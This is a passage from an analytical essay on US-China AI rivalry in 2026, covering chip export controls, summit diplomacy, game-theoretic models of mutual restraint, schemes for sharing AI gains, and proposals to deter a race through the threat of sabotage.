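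Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said this is because China is trying to build its own chip industry, and that it is probably many years behind. If he is right about the motive, China is giving up computing power now to avoid depending on a rival that could cut it off later. That would suggest distrust, but not necessarily a belief that AI competition is zero-sum.

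The United States tightened its export controls again just before the Shenzhen summit. Chinese companies had been able to rent access abroad to chips they couldn't buy. Under a new rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi.

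In October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, also from AsiaOne, reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public and does not cover foreigners who use Chinese AI through websites or apps. Those exceptions would let Chinese companies keep winning users abroad, so the draft seems intended more to protect unpublished methods than to hold other countries back in general.

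The same officials can pursue both export controls and safety talks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new chip rule. Berkowitz reports that Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also focused on creating the incident channel during talks before the September summit. Bessent says that the agreement on military AI has "nothing to do with competition". Someone who wants to win the race and also fears an accident could consistently support both the rule and the channel.

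### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He wrote the same day that the United States was "leading China, and all others", and he has repeatedly said the leading nation "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). At the White House ten days later, Xi called for AI safeguards and Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

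According to Reuters, Trump told reporters in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on 19 November, the day he met Xi, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

These remarks are more consistent than they look. A president can dismiss the idea of human extinction and still want a warning if a Chinese AI system starts attacking American networks. He can also reject rules written by dozens of countries and accept a deal with one rival. Anyone who cared mainly about the lead would ask for the condition he attached in November, so his change in tone may mean he came to see guardrails as less of a threat to that lead, rather than that he changed his mind about what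 the race was about.

Xi called for human control of AI in September and again in November. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the need for cooperation on AI was growing. But Chinese officials also accused the United States of trying to build a monopoly, and the state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan for pacing a "Cold War playbook". China has a diplomatic reason to sound cooperative. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expects China's influence in international organisations to grow as the United States dismisses global governance of AI.

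Public statements have been a poor guide to when the two governments would agree. Throughout 2025 and 2026, American officials talked about winning and China said it wanted cooperation, but the governments resumed official talks only in 2026.

### Why did the governments start talking?

At least four things could explain the movement in 2026. Each leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | Chip controls | What they agree on | When they agree |
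|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders think the prize is smaller | Looser | Anything, including limits on speed | After they stop talking about one winner |
| Leaders fear a shared catastrophe more | Could stay tight | Accidents and human control | After frightening incidents |
| China is catching up | Looser, if holding China back looks hopeless | Measures that keep the two sides level | As the gap closes |
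| Ordinary bargaining | Vary with the rest of the deal | Whatever costs least | At summits, alongside trade |

Of the possible reasons for agreement, the record least supports the idea that the two countries came to see less to gain from leading in AI. A week before the September summit, Trump was still saying that the leader "wins". In November, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their technological lead, and the US government tightened its chip controls the same week.

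Fear of a catastrophe fits the subjects of the agreements well, but it fits their timing less well. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that worry about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit. But if official talks restarted in May, the OpenAI incident in July can't have caused the restart, although it may have led to the incident channel. The fact sheet's reference to the "next exchange" also suggests the dialogue was already under way. Leaders did have an earlier reason to worry, because Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model in April over its hacking ability. But the governments had also made statements about catastrophic harm and human control in 2023 and 2024, before any of these events.

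An article in Lawfare argues from China's progress that a truce makes more sense the closer a military technology race is. If both countries got transformative AI at about the same time, the balance of power would survive. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) adds that export controls only delay China's development of very powerful AI, so Washington should plan for a world with two AI powers. This is sound advice for a government that thinks neither side can pull away, but a government that expects a small lead to become decisive would race harder.

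A closer race has not consistently led to cooperation. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and according to Brundage and Werner, it outperformed several leading American models with far less computing power. Trump called the release a wake-up call, and his administration spent the rest of the year promoting American dominance. China's progress may have helped bring about the talks of 2026, but it also preceded the hostility of 2025.

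Bargaining best explains the timing. The September fact sheet listed the AI dialogue alongside Chinese purchases of American coal and lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Brundage and Werner had suggested in April 2025 that Trump's taste for deals might make cooperation on AI easier, because he cared less than earlier presidents about shared values. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks the two sides prefer to start with easy subjects such as farm trade, and considers AI and chip controls contentious. Bargaining therefore explains why the AI agreements are so thin, but not why the leaders included AI at all when they could have agreed only on trade.

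These explanations can all be partly true, and agreements that require few concessions provide little evidence for one over another. Suppose a government that takes the shared hazard seriously has a 95 percent chance of accepting an incident channel, and one that thinks only about winning has an 80 percent chance. Someone who considered the two kinds of government equally likely should, after seeing the agreement, be only 54 percent confident that the government takes the hazard seriously. If the chances of accepting a verified limit on training were 40 and 2 percent, agreement to such a limit should raise that confidence from 50 to 95 percent.

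A breakdown in trade relations would help show why the two governments agreed to the incident channel. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip controls and an unfinished tariff deal could strain the relationship. If the channel was only part of a trade bargain, it would probably fall out of use when the bargain collapsed. If both governments fear an accident, they would probably keep it open during a quarrel, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

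Even limited agreements might matter. Samm Sacks told the Associated Press before the September summit that Trump and Xi didn't need a formal agreement and only had to create "political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Officials in either country who want stronger safeguards could then point to their own leader's words. Babic and Wong see avoiding mistakes, such as overestimating a threat or using AI recklessly in a conflict, as one benefit of cooperation. An incident channel could help prevent both kinds of mistake.

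### Is mutual restraint rational?

Two law professors, Craig Martin and Michael Kelly, think the governments should go much further. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that rules for developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited.

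The first claim depends on the second, because no state can choose mutual restraint by itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing unless inspectors can catch cheats. With the payoffs used earlier, cheating on a restrained rival brings 4 instead of 3. If inspectors catch the cheat early enough, the rival starts racing too and both get 2. When the chance of this is at least 50 percent, cheating brings no more than 3 on average, so keeping the agreement is rational even without a further penalty. Wagman's more general condition is that each side needs enough confidence that the other is also constrained.

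It is much less certain that inspectors could do this for AI. Several of the methods they would need are years from being ready, and an early warning helps only if the rival can still catch up.

In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du expect no slowdown. They describe a prisoner's dilemma in which Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing fears falling further behind. They see a similar problem with disclosure, and add that reporting a failure may reveal a weakness to attackers. They therefore propose the narrower goal of containing AI-driven cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. Both countries have an interest in this, and neither would have to share its best models or trust the other.

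Zhang and Du could be right about the payoffs without Martin and Kelly being wrong, because an enforceable agreement would help both sides in a prisoner's dilemma. In practice, the two positions differ on how much could be verified under an agreement.

A verified agreement would still have to offer China something. Brookings reports that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has proposed agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI and "modest constraints" on America's. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He concludes that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

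A simple example shows how a threat could work. Suppose China values winning at 100, losing at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. It thinks a race has a 15 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that it would otherwise have a 30 percent chance of winning. Racing is then worth about 37 to China, so it would refuse a permanent freeze in second place worth 30. It would accept the freeze if American pressure lowered the value of racing by 10 points. It would also accept if it put the risk of catastrophe at 35 percent, because racing would then be worth less than 29.

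But the threat has to be conditional. If China expects the United States to keep tightening chip controls whether or not China slows down, it gains nothing by agreeing and has one more reason to build its own chips.

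## Can the gains from AI be shared so that restraint pays?

American pressure is one way to make racing less attractive to China. A promise to share the winner's gains is another, and it could also give the United States a reason to hold back.

### How much must the loser get?

Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100. If either races, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A side that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both hold back, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of winning.

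Without sharing, each side gets 50 if both hold back and 80 if it races alone. Both therefore race and get 40 on average, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the winner must give the loser a fixed share, L. Mutual restraint is still worth 50, because each side is as likely to receive L as to give it. But racing alone is worth only 80 percent of 100 − L, which is at most 50 when L is at least 37.5, so neither side then gains by racing alone.

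| Loser's share | Both restrain | Races alone | Both race | Restrains alone | How sure a side must be of its rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 | 40 | 0 | Certainty is not enough |
| 37.5 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 100% |
| 45 | 50 | 44 | 40 | 36 | 40% |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 | Any level will do |

A share slightly above 37.5 produces an assurance game, in which a side holds back only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. Each further point makes trust less important, and with an equal split a side loses nothing by holding back alone.

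The share that the loser needs to receive for both sides to hold back gets smaller as racing becomes more dangerous. The minimum is 16.7 if racing carries a 40 percent risk, and 47.4 if the risk is 5 percent. If the two sides disagree about the danger, the share must be large enough to restrain the less worried one.

### Income, access, technology and promises

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things that could be shared: income from AI, access to finished systems, and the resources needed to build them. *Sharing the AI Windfall* adds assurances that the leader will not take certain actions.

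| What the leader shares | Example | Can the leader take it back? | Does it help the other side race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Cash, or shares in AI companies | It can stop future payments | Only if the money goes into AI |
| Access to models | Use of a model over the internet | Yes, at any time | Somewhat, though the leader can monitor use |
| Technology | Training methods or a model's parameters | No | Yes |
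| Promises not to use a lead | No AI with certain offensive abilities | Yes, by breaking the promise | No |

Money is the most flexible of these, but part of the prize may be power that money cannot replace. Suppose 60 of the 100 points in the example are income and 40 are military power that the winner keeps. The loser would then need 37.5 of the 60 income points. If income were only 30 points, no payment would be large enough.

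*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which changes it. Benefit-sharing alone might not persuade China to give up its most advanced AI work, because the United States could later keep complete control of the technology and leave China with little. Power-sharing could include giving others a say in how the leader uses its most advanced models.

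Giving access is safer for the leader, which could offer models one to three generations old, limit their speed, and cut off access if the other side broke the agreement. But access is also a poor guarantee, because the leader could cut it off for any other reason.

Some sharing requires nothing in return because it directly benefits the giver. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in space to prevent satellite collisions.

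### How shared knowledge could buy restraint

Stafford and Trager's draft *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models a deal in which a leader shares technology with a laggard that agrees not to race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants and helps countries run them safely.

In the model, one state starts ahead of another. In each period, both can pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery, cause an accident that harms both states, or do both. One of the discoveries will produce transformative AI and end the race, but nobody knows in advance which one. The winner then gains something in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss.

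Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. It keeps the final discovery. The leader is then certain to win, while the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Accidents also become rarer, because only one state experiments and the other uses designs that the leader has already tested. If either side cheats, both go back to racing permanently.

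The constant gap keeps the deal stable because the laggard can always threaten to race again. Cash payments would let the gap grow. Suppose the leader could stop paying once it was five discoveries ahead, because the laggard would then have no hope of catching up. The laggard would foresee this and start racing at a gap of four. The leader would foresee that and stop paying at three, and so on until there was no deal. Cash can still work if discoveries are rare, because the payments would then last a long time.

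Whether a deal to share the gains works also depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race. If it is two behind, both sides accept the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because the laggard is no longer much of a threat.

Raising the stakes can make a deal possible. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing in this example from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard accepts however far behind it is, but the leader no longer minds a race enough to share anything. The deal also fails if ordinary AI is so valuable that both would rather do their own research and keep what they find.

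Their main result holds only if each discovery is unlikely to produce transformative AI. A government that thinks the race is nearly over therefore has less reason to accept, since it would receive technology only briefly before losing.

Perfect monitoring is not always necessary. A laggard that researches in secret has to fund the work and may cause an accident that reveals it, so under some conditions it does better by keeping the deal. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share technology on a fixed schedule. But a run of bad luck could leave the leader with nothing new to share, and the laggard couldn't tell this from cheating.

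It is hard to say whether the United States and China are the right distance apart. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes an American lead of about seven months, while the Asia Society's figure is two or three. The model measures the gap in discoveries, and nobody knows how many discoveries a month's lead represents. China would also have to let the United States win, and Salib expects it to refuse.

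### How good is the nuclear comparison?

Stafford and Trager base their idea on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between those that had it and those that didn't. The superpowers then added promises of help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. About 40 countries can make nuclear weapons today, but only nine have them, including the five that had them in 1968.

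This history is good evidence that the offer helped to get the treaty signed, but weaker evidence that it stopped countries from building bombs. Several studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. One of these studies also found that countries in the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme, but this may be because countries that did not want the bomb were more willing to join. Other countries felt safe without the bomb because a nuclear power had promised to defend them.

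The scholar Dane Swango rejects the idea that the NPT was a trade. He argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and that it also shared technology with some non-members. Suppliers mostly began to require membership in return for help after India's nuclear test in 1974.

The larger problem with applying this bargain to the United States and China is that the superpowers offered technology to countries that stayed out of their race, and did not use it to restrain each other. China was one of the five countries that the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons. A closer equivalent would be a joint American and Chinese offer of AI to countries that agreed not to develop the most advanced systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise presents shared benefits mainly as a way to attract countries that are not at the frontier.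 It also discusses a proposal for member countries to restrict trade in AI products with countries that fail to meet international standards.

### A matchmaker that charges for danger

Cooperation can speed up a race. If two companies pool their data and computing power, they may both have a powerful AI sooner, with less time to make it safe. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes that an intermediary arrange such deals and charge for the danger they add. A Pigouvian charge, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm an activity causes.

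In Kapelko's model, which builds on Tan's, an AI's chance of being safe after τ years of safety research is 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is how fast the research progresses. With λ at 0.2 and five years of research, the chance is 63.2 percent.

Suppose two equal companies make a deal that raises the value of each one's AI by 5 percent. If that value would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year, the companies will be ready to deploy about three months earlier. The chance of safety falls to 61.3 percent. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of damage to each company, the deal adds nearly 4 units to the expected damage.

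The matchmaker would charge roughly that amount and spend it on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Without the charge, the companies would deploy sooner and safety research would go no faster. Companies would use the matchmaker because it could find partners with complementary resources, settle the terms and check compliance more cheaply than they could themselves. If a company bypassed the matchmaker, it would exclude that company from future deals.

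The fee has to stay below both the value of the deal and the cost of arranging the deal privately. If a catastrophe cost ten times as much, the fee in the example would be nearly 38. Companies that stood to gain only 10 between them would call off the deal, which would avoid the extra danger but raise nothing for research. If they could arrange the deal privately for 5, they might do that instead.

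Kapelko proves that, under certain conditions, the research fund would eventually close Tan's suicide region, where players would rather deploy at a loss than wait. The smaller the follower's share of the value, the safer AI must be before the region closes. With the costs from Tan's earlier example (10 for deployment and 100 for a catastrophe), AI must be 95 percent likely to be safe if the follower gets a quarter of the value, and 98.75 percent if it gets a tenth. If the follower gets nothing, the region never closes completely. The matchmaker makes sharing the prize less urgent, but sharing is still needed.

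The plan also fails if too much of the research makes AI more capable, because more deals would then bring deployment forward faster than they improve safety. Kapelko suggests funding only projects that score low on a measure of how much they improve capabilities, but admits that some useful safety research may always improve capabilities too. The proposal is entirely theoretical, and its fee depends on the cost of a catastrophe, which nobody can reliably estimate. The plan would also do little about rivalry between states, because export controls already block most deals between American and Chinese developers.

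### What have companies and governments promised?

The best-known plan for companies is the Windfall Clause of 2019. A company that signed it would agree in advance to donate part of its profits if they ever passed a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output.

Such donations could help people who lose their jobs to AI, but would do less to slow a race. Suppose that in the opening example the winner gives 37.5 to charity instead of to the loser. Mutual restraint is then worth about 31 and racing alone 50, so both still race, because the gift reduces both payoffs by the same proportion. It would encourage restraint only if a catastrophe were worse than losing, since the smaller prize would then justify less risk. To remove the temptation to race, companies would have to pay each other, for instance by exchanging shares in advance, which competition authorities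 might not allow.

OpenAI came closest to adopting a windfall commitment. Its original structure capped investors' returns and sent anything above the cap to a non-profit. According to Dennis and colleagues, no other company in the AI supply chain had a comparable obligation in early 2025. Anthropic's legal form lets it weigh the public benefit against profit but does not require it to give any profit away.

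OpenAI got approval for a new for-profit structure in October 2025. Nolan (2025) reports that OpenAI's non-profit foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and helping society cope with AI, including job losses. The promised money is about $3 for each person in the world, and it does not compensate rivals for slowing down.

Another OpenAI commitment changed before it could take effect. Some terms of its partnership with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. In February 2026 the companies said they had not changed the contract's definition of AGI or the process for deciding when OpenAI had reached it. Two months later they announced that revenue payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison (2026) takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Neither company broke a promise, since both agreed to the change, but a commitment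 to the public or to a rival would be weak if the companies that made it could change it on their own.

Governments have promised much less money, and mostly to poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues list an American-led partnership that pledged $100 million in 2024 to widen access to AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 includes shared benefits among its principles, but neither initiative pays a rival to hold back. Foreign aid gives a reason to be cautious about larger promises, since only five of 31 wealthy countries met the UN target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

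### Threatening sabotage instead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a plan for deterring a bid for dominance, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would begin with covert sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. They think this situation will arise without any treaty, because no great power would let another gain such an advantage. To make it more stable, they suggest that states communicate, verify each other's projects and build data centres far from cities.

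In the opening example, if sabotage would leave a lone racer with nothing, a 37.5 percent chance that it would succeed would be enough to deter a side from racing alone, even if the loser of the race got no share. If sabotage only slowed the racer until its rival drew level, both would end up in a race worth 40 to each, and the chance of success would have to be 75 percent.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that delay is the more likely result. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Threatening wider attacks might deter a rival more but would also make war more likely.

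The threat also needs a clear trigger. Hendrycks has suggested AI that does AI research without human help, but MIRI points out that automation increases gradually, so no single step may seem to justify an attack. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can see more easily.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that watching chips and data centres could miss progress from better algorithms. A state might overlook a real breakthrough, attack a harmless project, or strike first because it feared its rival was about to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests reducing the uncertainty with early agreements against secret projects, including a ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines.

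Better security could make deterrence more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour deterrence over racing, warn that if developers learned to block spies and cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

A threat of sabotage and an offer to share the gains can work together. If the loser in the example were guaranteed 20 points, a 22 percent chance of ruinous sabotage would be enough to deter a lone racer. MIRI also sees promise in combining threats with credible assurances that the other side will share in the benefits.

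### Would the winner keep its promise?

The example so far assumes that the winner shares its gains as promised. That promise matters most when one side has raced alone, but that side has already broken an agreement to hold back. If it would also break its promise to share, racing alone is worth 80 again.

Suppose the rivals agree to split the prize of 100 equally, but each is unsure whether the winner will pay. A lone racer then expects to hand over 50 multiplied by the chance of payment. That chance must be at least 75 percent for the expected payment to reach the 37.5 needed to make restraint worthwhile. If it is below 37.5 percent, even a promise of the whole prize is not enough.

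*Sharing the AI Windfall* lists several ways to make promises more believable, including treaties, outside inspectors, a record of keeping smaller promises, and valuable assets that a state would forfeit if it cheated. China could also halt an AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could start again if the United States broke its word. But a state with a decisive advantage might be able to ignore all of these with few consequences. Rivals who believed this would happen might refuse a deal, even if they were wrong.

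Supporters of MAIM use the same problem to argue for threats. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* points out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. A partial answer would be to build an AI that refuses to threaten other countries, but those countries would need a way to check that it would refuse and that its owner could not retrain it.

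Paying in advance creates the opposite problem, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Stafford and Trager avoid both problems by having the leader pay in instalments while the laggard can still return to the race. But their model ends when one side develops transformative AI, and the leader promises nothing after that. Their bargain can therefore discourage racing on the way to superintelligence without assuring the loser of good treatment afterwards.

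A winner would have a reason to keep sharing its gains if it still needed the loser's markets, factories or raw materials, or feared the loser's nuclear weapons. Promises to share are therefore most believable when the winner's advantage is limited. Companies in the same country can also rely on a court to enforce a contract between them, as long as the government remains stronger than the winner, but no court could force a superpower with a decisive advantage to share.
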